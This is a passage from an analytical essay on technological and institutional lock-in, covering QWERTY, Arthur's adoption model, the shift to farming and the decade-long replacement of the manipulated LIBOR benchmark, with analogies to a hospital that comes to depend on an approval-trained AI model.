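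That defends the concept but not the claim that QWERTY is inefficient, which relied on the Navy's figure. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call the keyboard's supposed inefficiency one of the misconceptions that David's article helped establish. QWERTY shows that a standard can outlast the problem it was meant to solve, but it is poor evidence that a market will keep a product when a much better one is available.

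### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed mathematically how a small lead could become permanent. He set out his model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses technology A or B and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier people chose.

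For example, suppose an adopter's favourite is worth 10 and the alternative is worth 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the values are:

| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + n_A | 6 + n_B |
| Prefers B | 6 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

Someone who prefers B will still choose A if 6 + n_A is greater than 10 + n_B, which happens when A leads by more than 4. Until one technology has such a lead, everyone picks their favourite (assuming they also do so in a tie), and each choice moves the lead up or down by one at random.

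Suppose the first adopter prefers B and the next six prefer A, so A leads by 6 to 1. The next person who prefers B gets 12 from A and only 11 from B, and so chooses A. That widens the lead and makes A even more attractive to the next person. From then on both types choose A, and even a long run of people who prefer B can't reverse the lead.

In this example, A and B are equally likely to win, and one of them wins after 25 adopters on average. Once A leads by 3 adopters, it has an 80% chance of winning. If 60% of adopters instead prefer B, A still wins about 12% of the time, even though adopters would be better off on average if everyone used B.

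Subsidies work only if they are large or early. When A leads by 5, a payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to persuade the next person who prefers B to choose B. After another 100 people have chosen A, the payment must exceed 101. Arthur warned that a small subsidy would fail to revive the losing technology, while a large one could drive out the winner.

The result depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. If each earlier adopter instead reduced a technology's value by 1, as might happen when users compete for a scarce input, both types of adopter would choose the trailing technology once the other led by more than 4, so the market would stay close to an even split. Arthur also noted that two technologies could share the market if their increasing returns eventually levelled off.

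No one in the model replaces a technology they have chosen, so switching costs play no part in it. The model explains why a new hospital might buy the AI system that other hospitals use, but not why a hospital that already has the system would keep it after discovering a fault.

### When lock-in is a market failure

Arthur's 1989 paper also includes an example in which the losing technology would have been better for everyone in the long run. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce its payoffs, some of which are:

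| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 34 |

The first adopter chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and that choice makes A more attractive to the second adopter. After 100 people have chosen A, it is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead.

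Liebowitz and Margolis object that this leaves out people who could profit by preventing the mistake. Suppose a company owns B and A has no users yet. If B's value rises evenly between the figures in the table, the company could win over the first 20 adopters by paying them about 63 in total. After that, B would be at least as attractive as A without payments, and the company could recover the subsidy from later customers.

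They also argue that adopters who knew the payoffs and expected 100 others to join them would choose B from the start. The argument works if each person expects the others to choose B, but someone who expected everyone else to choose A would do better to choose A too, getting 20 instead of 4. Arthur's 1989 paper finds that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely. Foresight therefore helps most when someone, such as an owner or a government, can persuade people that others will choose the better technology.

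In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. First-degree path dependence is harmless persistence, as when a hospital stays with one of two equally good filing systems. In second-degree path dependence, people make the best choice they can with the information they have and later learn that an alternative would have been better, but switching now would cost more than it would gain. Third-degree path dependence is a remediable mistake. People could have known that another option was better and had a feasible way to adopt it whose benefits exceeded its costs, but they did not adopt it.

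Liebowitz and Margolis count only remediable mistakes as market failures. Correcting harmless persistence would gain nothing, and correcting an honest mistake at a cost greater than the benefit would leave people worse off. They also count the cost of organizing a change. If a million people would benefit from switching together, but bringing them together would cost more than they would gain, there is no market failure.

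This is a sensible test of whether the market could have done better, but it does not measure how long the harm will last. Suppose a hospital bought a letter-writing model when nobody could have known about its fault, and replacing it would now cost more than the harm it does. An economist could find no market failure even though patients could keep receiving faulty letters indefinitely. A permanent proxy failure might therefore be second-degree path dependence, which Liebowitz and Margolis accept is common.

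### Switching costs and network effects

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) separates two reasons why people keep a product. Switching costs discourage customers from leaving a supplier they have used before. Network effects make a product more valuable when other people use compatible ones, so customers' choices depend on each other. Someone who could change messaging apps in a minute might still stay because all their friends use the old one.

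Switching costs give a supplier power over its existing customers. Suppose two suppliers offer equally good models, and changing from one to the other would cost a hospital $30,000. If the rival charges $100,000 for the remaining year of a contract, the current supplier can charge almost $130,000 without losing the hospital. Knowing this, suppliers may compete for new customers with large introductory discounts, which may offset what those customers overpay later.

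Farrell and Klemperer accept that this competition for new customers is sometimes as good as ordinary competition. More often, they think, incompatibility weakens competition and helps established firms. A hospital might refuse a better model because the improvement was worth only $20,000, less than the cost of switching, and its supplier would then have less reason to improve. They therefore favour cautious public policies that support compatibility, such as common formats that let customers take their data elsewhere.

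Compatibility makes it easier for the hospital to switch suppliers, but it may not help the hospital stop using approval-trained models altogether, because that would still require doctors who could write letters. Easy switching between suppliers might even encourage the hospital to depend more on these models, because relying on them would seem less risky.

### Why political institutions may be harder to change

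Markets help correct some mistakes because a company can profit by offering something better. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that this pressure is weaker in politics. Dissatisfied customers can often buy from someone else, while political change usually takes the support of many people, each of whom can leave the work to the rest. Laws also apply to people who never agreed to them, and those in power can change the rules in their own favour.

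Pierson added that politics is so complex that it is hard to tell which policy caused a bad result. Politicians who face an election soon have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that will arrive in twenty years. Many institutions are also designed to be hard to change. For example, a constitution's drafters may require a two-thirds majority for amendments so that their opponents can't easily undo their work.

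Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that lock-in is common in markets, but they are less confident that it is rare in institutions outside markets. Slaves could not buy a better institution, and people living under a dictator may have no enforceable way to pay the dictator to leave. They accept that bad arrangements might last a long time where people lack such voluntary alternatives.

David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives a reason for lock-in that also applies inside organizations. People coordinate by using shared experience to predict what others will do. An organization also needs channels and codes for passing on information, which David compares to highly durable equipment. A hospital that replaced its AI model might have to rebuild the routines by which doctors, pharmacists and patients understand each other, even if the new software were free.

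Governments can make an error last longer, but they can also solve coordination problems that a market could not, by ordering changes that no individual could make. Arthur used driving on one side of the road as an example of lock-in, since no driver can safely change sides alone. Sweden's government moved all traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967.

### When adoption lowers quality

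Arthur's technologies become more valuable as they spread. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who save effort by accepting AI output without checking it. The practice could spread even as the output got worse. Hila writes the value of such delegation to one person as

U_A = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r·n_A

where n_A is the number of people who delegate, P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort required, and r is the coordination gain from each additional person who works the same way. In Arthur's example, the part of the value that did not come from other adopters was fixed. Here it depends on quality, which can change with adoption.

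Hila expects quality to fall eventually because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to evaluate the output. The paper is not entirely consistent about when the decline starts. In the text, quality can improve until adoption passes a threshold, but in the accompanying formula it falls throughout.

Suppose quality starts at 20 and falls by 0.16 with each person who delegates. Delegating takes 2 units of effort, and each earlier delegator adds a coordination gain of 0.1. Checking everything keeps quality at 20 but takes 4 units of effort, and each earlier checker adds the same gain of 0.1 for other checkers. The first person gets 20/2 = 10 by delegating and 20/4 = 5 by checking, so they delegate.

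After 100 people have delegated, quality has fallen from 20 to 4, but the value of delegating has risen from 10 to 12 because the coordination gain has risen from 0 to 10, while the ratio of quality to effort has fallen from 10 to 2. Someone who checked alone would still get only 5. If all 100 had checked, the value of checking would have reached 15, so choices that made sense to each person have left the group worse off.

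Lock-in requires coordination gains large enough to hide or outweigh the loss of quality. If each delegator added a gain of only 0.02, delegating would become less attractive than checking after about 83 people, and newcomers would start to check.

The remedy depends on whether people would keep checking once everyone was doing it. In the numerical example, a person who went back to delegating while the others kept checking would get about 10 instead of 15, so an agreement to check would need little enforcement. Hila instead describes the wider social problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, no matter what the others do. An agreement would then need enforcement, such as audits or penalties. Hila proposes both shared norms within groups and rules set by institutions.

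The paper contains no data, so it cannot show how quickly quality would fall or how large the coordination gains are. Hila also describes other stable outcomes, including one in which a minority continues to check. Even widespread delegation might last only until undetected errors multiplied. The model gives a coherent reason why a worsening practice could spread, but no evidence that it would last.

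### What the models imply for AI

If AI systems become more useful as more people adopt them, these models suggest that early luck could determine which system becomes standard, and that changing course will be easier before a standard is established. They also suggest that AI could remain popular while its results got worse, because existing customers would be slow to leave even if a newcomer might choose another system. Public institutions could be slower still.

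The flaws of an approval-trained model can be harder to recognize than those of a slow keyboard. Typing speed is easy to measure, yet economists still argued for years about which keyboard was faster. High ratings can hide a proxy failure, so the hospital's managers might overestimate how much they benefit from their model. Liebowitz and Margolis propose a solution in which a company profits by selling something better, but this works only if buyers can recognize that it is better. Hila argues that AI companies can instead profit by making their products seem trustworthy.

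The economic models also include only adopters' gains and losses, leaving out harm to others, such as the hospital's patients. A company that offered a safer AI model might therefore find few buyers, even if the benefits to patients far exceeded the price.

Arthur assumed that a technology stays the same after someone adopts it, but AI suppliers can update a model that customers already use. An update could remove a fault without any customer having to switch, or introduce one for every customer at once. Customers can also use two models side by side, or use AI for some tasks and people for others, which makes it easier to test alternatives and leave gradually.

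In Arthur's model, B keeps its original value while nobody uses it, but a human fallback may get worse as people retire or forget their skills. In the earlier example, a person who preferred B got 12 from A and 11 from B when A led by 6 to 1. If B lost 1 unit of value a year through disuse, A's advantage for that person would grow from 1 to 6 in five years, even with no new adopters.

New inventions can weaken lock-in. In Arthur's model, lock-in lasts forever partly because nobody ever invents a third technology. In their 1996 article, Liebowitz and Margolis point out that personal computers replaced mainframes and Windows replaced DOS. A new AI model could likewise replace even a firmly established one if it were enough of an improvement to justify switching.

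## The shift to farming and whether people could go back

People have depended on farming for thousands of years, whereas new inventions have ended many other cases of lock-in within decades. Clarke uses the shift from hunting and gathering to farming as a precedent for dependence that lasts even though the technology cannot resist its removal. Clarke suggests that farming arguably made human life worse on average for millennia, through epidemics, hard physical labour and a poorer diet. Communities still couldn't easily give it up, because foraging would not have fed their larger populations and they had probably lost some of the skills needed to forage.

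The shift to farming is a precedent for AI only if early farming left people worse off and unable to go back. Researchers disagree about how far either was true.

### How the ratchet works

At first, people could stop farming and go back to foraging. At low population densities, foraging provides more food per hour of work than farming. As more people forage in the same area, each extra hour of foraging brings in less, while an hour of farming brings in about as much as before if there is spare land to clear. *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024) describes a critical density at which some farming becomes worthwhile. If the population later falls or wild food becomes more plentiful, people can give up farming again.

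But farming also makes the population grow. It increases the density of edible plants and animals, so the same land can feed more people. Settled life makes it easier to raise a large family, and children can do useful work on a farm. Once there are more people than wild food can support, the community as a whole can no longer go back. Lenton and Scheffer call this a ratchet effect.

In a hypothetical valley, wild food can support 100 people and farming can support 500. If 80 foragers take up farming and their numbers grow by 0.5% a year, the population passes 100 after about 45 years and reaches 500 after about 370. Everyone could return to foraging until the population passes 100, but at 500, a return would force at least 400 people to leave or starve. A single family could still abandon its fields and live on wild food, as long as few others did the same.

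Weisdorf (2008), in *Why did the First Farmers Toil?*, uses a mathematical model to explain why the larger population might also have worked harder. A person's food surplus in the model is

s = w − (βl + R)

where w is the food energy they produce, l is the hours they work, β is the energy they burn in an hour's work, and R is the energy their body uses at rest. A larger surplus means more surviving children. Farming requires a fixed amount of work, such as preparing the land, before it yields any food.

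When farming becomes productive enough to be worthwhile, it raises the surplus and families grow. More people then share the same land, so an hour's work produces less. The surplus shrinks until each adult again raises one surviving child, but people now work longer hours than their foraging ancestors did. Weisdorf compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each family gains from having more children but the resulting population growth leaves everyone working harder. The trap depends on people using extra food to raise larger families.

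Other changes would have made it harder to return to foraging. People who farmed for generations had less reason to teach their children how to forage, and clearing land for crops and animals left less wild food. Farming groups also took foragers' land. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (Bowles, 2011) suggests that farmers may have invested more in weapons because raiders could steal their grain and livestock. The farmers' greater numbers would then have helped them replace neighbouring groups.

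According to Lenton and Scheffer, European data suggest that farming spread there mainly because farmers moved, and less because foragers copied them. Farmers may therefore have displaced many foragers who had never come to depend on farming. To that extent, the spread of farming reflects conquest or migration more than lock-in.

### Whether early farmers were worse off

Bowles compared how much food energy people got from an hour of farming and an hour of foraging. Nobody recorded the first farmers' working hours, so Bowles used data on more recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools. The estimates include time spent processing grain and allow for grain that farmers lost in storage or kept as seed. Processing could take longer than growing the crop. Grinding the maize from one hour's cultivation in Mexico in 1944 would have taken more than two hours with stone tools.

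On average, farming yielded 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging yielded 1,662, so farming was 63% as productive. Adjusting for the longer wait for a harvest and the risk of crop failure reduced the figure to 58 or 59%. Most of the likely biases favour farming, since recent farmers had better crops and metal tools, while recent foragers often lived on poor land. But the samples were small and foragers' returns varied widely. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below 0.5% in one statistical test and below 8% in another.

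A family could still gain by farming a little, because it would give up its least productive foraging first. If gathering small seeds yielded 700 kilocalories an hour, switching to a crop that yielded 1,000 would help, even if hunting yielded far more. By the same reasoning, the family should have kept its most productive foraging. Bowles therefore looks to population growth and military strength to explain why farming eventually replaced foraging almost entirely.

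Early farming may have taken only modestly more work than foraging. In comparative data that Bowles reports, small-scale farmers without draught animals spent 8% more energy on work each day than foragers did. Farmers with draught animals, who came later, spent 60% more. Weisdorf, however, cites a study in which adults among the Dobe Bushmen, foragers in southern Africa, worked only 12 to 19 hours a week.

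Skeletons provide more direct evidence about health, because disease and poor nutrition in childhood can stunt growth. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) reviews studies going back to the 1980s, most of which found that adults became shorter when farming arrived. A few found no decline in height or a small increase.

Shorter farmers were not necessarily less healthy, since height also depends on genes. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply with the shift to farming. To separate the effects of genes from those of living conditions, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the height of each of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from the long bones, with the height predicted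 from that person's DNA.

Relative to these predictions, people from the Neolithic, the period when farming arrived, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than earlier foragers. Adjusting for ancestry as well reduced the gap to about 2.8 cm, which was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore suggests that early farmers were in worse health, but does not establish it.

Even if farming stunted growth, the reason is uncertain. In New Scientist (2011), Bowles pointed out that early farmers may have been unhealthy because they lived close to each other and their animals. In that case, their poor health would not show that farming was a worse way to produce food. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) suggests that farmers' bodies may have diverted energy from growth to fighting disease and having children.

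At least some of the early harm from farming also seems to have diminished while people remained dependent on it. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Marciniak and colleagues likewise found that height improved relative to genetic predictions through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

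### Groups that delayed, mixed or abandoned farming

People often adopted farming slowly and only in part. Bowles notes that many communities grew some food for long periods without relying on it fully, and that domesticating rice in China may have taken 5,000 years. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* (2017) describes a pause of nearly a thousand years before farming spread into southern Scandinavia, even though foragers there had regular contact with farmers further south.

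People in Britain may have largely given up growing cereals after adopting them. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) argued that cereals reached Britain in about 4000 BC but did not last, and that Britons lived mainly by herding between 3300 and 1500 BC. They collected more than 700 radiocarbon dates from the remains of crops and edible wild plants, and used the number of dates from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived then and what they ate.

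In *Alternative strategies to agriculture* (2015), Stevens and Fuller estimated that the population of mainland Britain fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. The number of radiocarbon dates from wild foods fell to 30% of its earlier level, while the number from cereals fell to about 13% and then to almost nothing. The remaining population therefore seems to have relied more on wild food.

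The 2015 paper was a reply to Bishop's *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?* (2015), which used Scottish evidence to dispute that cereals were generally abandoned. Stevens and Fuller agreed that farming had continued on the Scottish islands, but replied that on the mainland only four of Bishop's 13 sites definitely had more than ten cereal grains. Without direct dates, the few grains at the other sites were weak evidence, because later grains can work their way into older soil. Of the crop remains that Stevens and Fuller had dated directly, 19% came from about 500 BC or later. Three of the four richer sites had dates between 3400 and 2900 BC. Stevens and Fuller accepted that farming might have lasted slightly longer in mainland Scotland than elsewhere on the British mainland, but this still left centuries without firm evidence of cereals.

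They also conceded that two dates on barley from East Lothian hinted at some cereal farming between 3000 and 2500 BC. A doctoral project at the University of York still treats it as an open question whether the decline was widespread or local.

Other evidence supports a broad decline. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, caution that the radiocarbon totals do not fully account for irregularities in the dating method. But they cite low rates of the tooth decay associated with eating cereals, chemical signs of a diet richer in animal protein, regrowing woodland and few settlements. This combination would be odd if cereal farming had continued as before.

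If Stevens and Fuller are right, a large population can stop depending on a staple crop, but the British case is not a clear example of the ratchet reversing. People kept their livestock, so they did not return to foraging. The population also fell sharply, and Stevens and Fuller think a change in climate made harvests less reliable. In the imaginary valley, a similar fall would cut the population from 500 to 125, close to the number that wild food could support.

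From about 2450 BC, people from continental Europe brought Beaker pottery to Britain, and cereal farming began to recover at about the same time. Over the following centuries, continental ancestry replaced about 93% of Britain's gene pool. Armit and Reich found no evidence of a large-scale violent invasion and suggest that underused land may have attracted the newcomers. A society could therefore live with few cereals for centuries, but its smaller population may have made it easier to replace.

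### Which step prevented a return

Population growth prevented whole societies from returning quickly to foraging. Lost skills would have been a serious obstacle, but people could have relearned them over time, especially if they still gathered some wild food or had foraging neighbours. Land could recover too. Pollen records in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) show forest growing back between 2900 and 2500 BC, probably because people had abandoned fields and pastures. But even with the skills relearned and the forest regrown, 500 people could not have lived by foraging in a valley with enough wild food for 100.

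Population growth ruled out a quick return to foraging, but a gradual one was still physically possible. If the valley's population fell by 1% a year because births remained below deaths, it would drop from 500 to 100 in about 160 years. But no generation would live to see the whole change, and neighbours could more easily displace the shrinking community, so competition could prevent even a gradual return.

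The shift to farming is a limited precedent for irreversible AI failures. It took thousands of years, and nobody chose it for humanity as a whole or had the authority to reverse it. Early farmers knew about hunger and disease, but they had not identified a fault in farming to correct, and they probably could not have compared their health with that of distant ancestors. The shift shows that dependence can outlast any memory of the alternative, but it is weak evidence of what people would do if they knew a system was harming them and had governments that could order its removal.

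AI also doesn't create more people to feed. The closest equivalent is work that an institution takes on only because AI makes it possible. If the hospital used its letter-writing model to treat three times as many patients, its original doctors could no longer write all the letters, even if they had kept their skills. Unlike the farmers, though, the hospital could increase its capacity to work without the model by hiring and training more doctors.

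## LIBOR, a manipulated benchmark that took a decade to replace

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an interest rate that lenders, borrowers and traders around the world used to calculate what they owed each other. Some of the banks that supplied the figures behind it gave false ones for years. Unlike early farmers, LIBOR's users learned what was wrong with the system they depended on, and they had governments that could act. Officials heard about the false figures in 2007 and 2008, but the last version of LIBOR did not end until September 2024.

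### How LIBOR worked

Every working day, large banks submitted estimates of the rate at which they could borrow from other banks, without collateral, just before 11 a.m. They gave a separate estimate for each currency and length of loan. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) counted ten currencies and fifteen lengths, for a total of 150 rates a day, each based on estimates from a panel of 6 to 18 banks. A company working for the British Bankers' Association calculated each rate by discarding the highest and lowest estimates and averaging the rest.

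A business might have a loan that charged LIBOR plus 2 percentage points, so it paid 6% when LIBOR was 4%. The bank could pass on changes in the general cost of borrowing, and the business got a rate that its bank did not set alone. Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, trace LIBOR to a group of London banks that introduced it in 1969 to attract borrowers such as the Shah of Iran.

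Most of the later growth came from derivatives, especially interest-rate swaps. In a swap, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a floating rate, such as LIBOR, on the same sum. The sum itself, called the notional value, never changes hands.

The banks' answers were a proxy for their actual borrowing costs. Real loans would have been a better guide, but there were too few. Duffie and Stein put all three-month unsecured borrowing by banks in dollars at roughly $1 billion on a typical day, while swaps based on the three-month rate had a notional value of about $100 trillion. A bank's answer was therefore often a judgement that nobody could check against a transaction, and the bank stood to gain or lose money depending on the resulting rate.

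### How one bank could move the average

Suppose eight banks report, and the calculation drops the two lowest and two highest figures. In the second row below, the bank whose true figure is 4.05% reports 4.00% instead. In the third, the bank at 4.04% does the same.

| | Dropped (low) | Averaged | Dropped (high) | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4.00, 4.01 | 4.02, 4.03, 4.04, 4.05 | 4.06, 4.07 | 4.035% |
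| One false report | 4.00, 4.00 | 4.01, 4.02, 4.03, 4.04 | 4.06, 4.07 | 4.025% |
| Two false reports | 4.00, 4.00 | 4.00, 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 | 4.06, 4.07 | 4.015% |

One false report lowers LIBOR by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point, which saves $1 million for a trader who owes three months of LIBOR on $40 billion of swaps. The false figure works even though the calculation discards it, because it pushes a low honest figure into the average and a high one out. Dropping the extremes limits the damage, since an absurd report of 1% would have had no more effect than one of 4.00%. But a false report of 4.00% is enough to lower the rate, and it looks the same as another bank's honest report of 4.00%.

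Traders at Barclays tried to profit in this way. According to the US derivatives regulator's account of its settlement with the bank (CFTC, 2012), from at least mid-2005 to autumn 2007 they frequently asked the employees responsible for Barclays' LIBOR figures to report particular rates. The employees often agreed, with replies such as "always happy to help". Many of the documented cases at banks involved misstatements of only a few basis points, according to Duffie and Stein.

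The financial crisis gave banks a second motive to misreport. The association published each bank's figures under its name, so a high figure could suggest that other banks no longer trusted that bank. From August 2007 to early 2009, senior managers at Barclays had its dollar figures lowered towards those of other banks, which they believed were also too low. Discarding extremes doesn't prevent this, because if every bank understates its borrowing costs by 0.3 percentage points, the average also falls by 0.3 points. A bank that reports honestly then looks weaker than the others.

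### From the first doubts to an official finding

The New York Fed's *Explanatory Note* dates the first signs of inaccurate reporting to autumn 2007. On 11 April 2008 a Barclays employee told a New York Fed analyst that Barclays was under-reporting to avoid standing out, and that other banks probably were too. CBS News quoted the transcript, in which the employee admits to not posting "an honest LIBOR". Senior officials at the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury received a briefing note on the problem the same day, and the first press report appeared five days later.

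On 1 June, Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, emailed proposals for reform to Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England. The proposals included audits of the banks' figures. King forwarded them to the British Bankers' Association, which ran LIBOR and represented the banks.

So by mid-2008 central bankers in both countries knew about the banks' under-reporting, although the Barclays employee had not mentioned manipulation for trading profit. Regulators began investigating in 2009. Barclays reached the first settlement on 27 June 2012, agreeing to pay $200 million to the CFTC, $160 million to the US Justice Department and £59.5 million to Britain's Financial Services Authority. By 2017, fines on banks had reached billions of dollars (Jones, 2017, *Britain to scrap Libor rate benchmark from end-2021*, Reuters).

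The British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior financial regulator, to decide what to do about LIBOR. In HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published* (September 2012), he called the system broken but "not beyond repair". He recommended regulating LIBOR, giving it a new administrator, checking banks' figures against transactions and waiting three months to publish each bank's figures.

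The Wheatley Review advised against replacing LIBOR, because a rapid change might destabilize markets and set off lawsuits. It also found no noticeable fall in LIBOR's use since the scandal. Most users who responded to its consultation wanted to keep some form of LIBOR.

### Why its users stayed

The review put the value of contracts tied to LIBOR at $300 trillion or more, and cited other estimates of up to $800 trillion. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC, 2023), the US committee that later organized the exit, estimated about $200 trillion for dollar LIBOR alone, ten times the size of the US economy. The FCA's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) repeats an official British estimate from 2020 of around $400 trillion across all currencies.

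These are mostly notional values, so they greatly exceed what anyone could have lost. Still, an error of one basis point on $200 trillion would shift $20 billion a year from one side of the contracts to the other. Many firms held contracts on both sides, so their gains and losses would partly cancel. A distortion could therefore be large in total but still give a typical user little reason to pay for a change.

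Contracts were a more concrete obstacle. Most had a fallback for days when LIBOR was missing, which was usually to ask several banks for quotes. That might work for a day or two, but if LIBOR ended for good, users would need quotes for a vast number of contracts, often from the same banks that had stopped supplying figures for LIBOR.

According to ARRC, without those quotes many floating-rate bonds would have become fixed-rate bonds at the last published LIBOR. Business loans would typically have moved to a much higher base rate, and the standard terms for swaps did not specify any payment in that case.

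Suppose a company had issued $100 million of bonds that paid LIBOR plus 1 point, and LIBOR ended when it stood at 5%. The company would owe 6% until the bonds matured. If market rates later fell to 2%, it would pay $3 million a year more than under a working benchmark. Its bondholders would receive that $3 million, so they might refuse to amend the terms. US law generally required every bondholder to agree to such a change.

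LIBOR also had the network effects that helped QWERTY, since trading was cheapest where everyone else traded. Each old loan could also create demand for new LIBOR contracts. A company with a ten-year loan at LIBOR needed a swap based on LIBOR to protect itself, because a swap based on another rate would leave it exposed to any gap between the two.

Duffie and Stein thought most users of derivatives didn't need a rate that reflected the risk of banks failing, and that many might have preferred one without that risk. But nobody wanted to move alone to a thinly traded alternative. The broker ICAP had sponsored a rival benchmark, the New York Funding Rate, but it attracted too little business to survive. It closed in August 2012, even though the Barclays settlement less than two months earlier had given LIBOR's users their best reason yet to leave.

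### How regulators ended it

In 2013 the G20 governments asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to review the main interest-rate benchmarks. The board decided in 2014 to strengthen LIBOR and develop alternatives at the same time. The Federal Reserve convened ARRC that November, and Britain, Japan, Switzerland and other countries set up similar committees.

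In June 2017 ARRC chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) to replace dollar LIBOR. SOFR measures the cost of actual overnight loans secured by US government debt. Duffie and Stein had considered a similar rate and noted that dealers financed about $590 billion of government securities in that market on a typical day. A trader would need far more money to distort a rate based on so many real loans. Britain chose SONIA, which uses actual overnight loans in sterling.

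Meanwhile, the attempt to repair LIBOR was failing. Its new administrator told banks to base their figures on transactions where they had any, but the banks still had to use judgement for most figures. Some banks left the panels, and regulators spent years persuading others to stay. The authorities knew LIBOR was weak but helped keep it in use because ending it suddenly would have been worse.

On 27 July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator responsible for LIBOR, said publicly that LIBOR's future was doubtful because the rate lacked active markets behind it (Bailey 2017, *The future of LIBOR*). He said the panel banks would support it until the end of 2021, after which the FCA would no longer need to "persuade, or compel" banks to take part (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons).

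US authorities had warned since 2013 that banks might leave, but ARRC says most users did not take this seriously until Bailey's speech. Firms that had been waiting for others to switch now had a deadline that applied to all of them.

Even so, many firms went on signing LIBOR contracts. In November 2020, according to the New York Fed's *SOFR transition*, US regulators told banks to stop by the end of 2021. Old contracts needed several different solutions:

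- **Derivatives:** in October 2020 the industry's trade association published a standard amendment, which replaced LIBOR in existing contracts between any two firms that had both accepted it. Clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of many derivatives, converted their contracts themselves. FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel* reported that these two steps covered most dollar derivatives.
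- **Loans and bonds under US law:** New York passed a law in April 2021, and Congress followed with the federal LIBOR Act in March 2022. The Act dealt with contracts that had no workable fallback, including those whose parties could not realistically agree on one. The Federal Reserve issued the rule that put it into effect in December 2022.
- **Contracts under English law:** the FCA ordered the administrator to keep publishing some rates in "synthetic" form, calculated by formula without any reports from banks. ICMA's *The cessation of synthetic US dollar LIBOR*, from a bond-market trade body, describes this as a temporary bridge for old contracts. Regulators banned its use in new ones.

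The dollar panels ended on 30 June 2023, eighteen months after the date in Bailey's speech. The last synthetic sterling rate was published on 28 March 2024, according to the FCA. The FCA's *Remaining synthetic US dollar LIBOR settings* (2024) confirmed that the regulator would not use its powers to extend the synthetic dollar rates again. Those rates ended on 30 September 2024, sixteen years after the Barclays employee's admission and twelve years after the Wheatley Review.

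ARRC says the US exit from LIBOR took "billions of dollars and millions of hours of work" by private firms, as well as work by officials and legislators. Nobody seems to have published an exact total. ARRC alone had 12 working groups with more than 400 firms, agencies and other organizations. It argues that much of this effort would have been unnecessary if the original contracts had included workable fallbacks.

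### What the exit depended on

A coordinator with legal power made the biggest difference in replacing LIBOR. Private firms did much of the work, and the amendment for derivatives was voluntary, but firms switched in large numbers only after a regulator had set a date. Legislation also bound parties who would not agree to change. No authority could have managed the switch alone, because the FCA controlled the rate but could not rewrite contracts governed by US law.

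The replacement rates mattered almost as much. Wheatley saw no obvious alternative in 2012, and a deadline then could have left users with the unworkable fallbacks. By the time dollar LIBOR ended, SOFR had been in use for five years.

Once users stopped adding new LIBOR contracts, dependence on the benchmark also fell as existing ones expired. Duffie and Stein cited an estimate that about 65% of existing interest-rate swaps would expire within five years. Entrenchment can therefore shrink without anyone paying to reverse it, provided that someone prevents new commitments from replacing the old ones.

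LIBOR's replacement is weaker evidence that people will remove a proxy because it has been gamed. Manipulation led to fines and reforms, but the rate became unsustainable because banks had largely stopped making the loans it was supposed to measure and no longer wanted to vouch for it. If those loans had remained common, a repaired LIBOR might still be in use. Regulators reformed its euro counterpart, EURIBOR, instead of abolishing it, even though Barclays had tried to manipulate that rate too.

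Even as LIBOR was being replaced, some companies offered new dollar benchmarks that, like LIBOR, reflected banks' unsecured borrowing costs. In 2023 an international body of securities regulators found that several of these fell short of its standards, although their administrators and auditors had vouched for them. The FCA warned that such rates could bring back many of LIBOR's risks.

A sceptic could reply that LIBOR was an easy case because people could understand and supervise every step. The formula was simple arithmetic, and investigators could read the traders' messages. Anyone who doubts SOFR can check the daily statistics the New York Fed publishes on the loans behind it.

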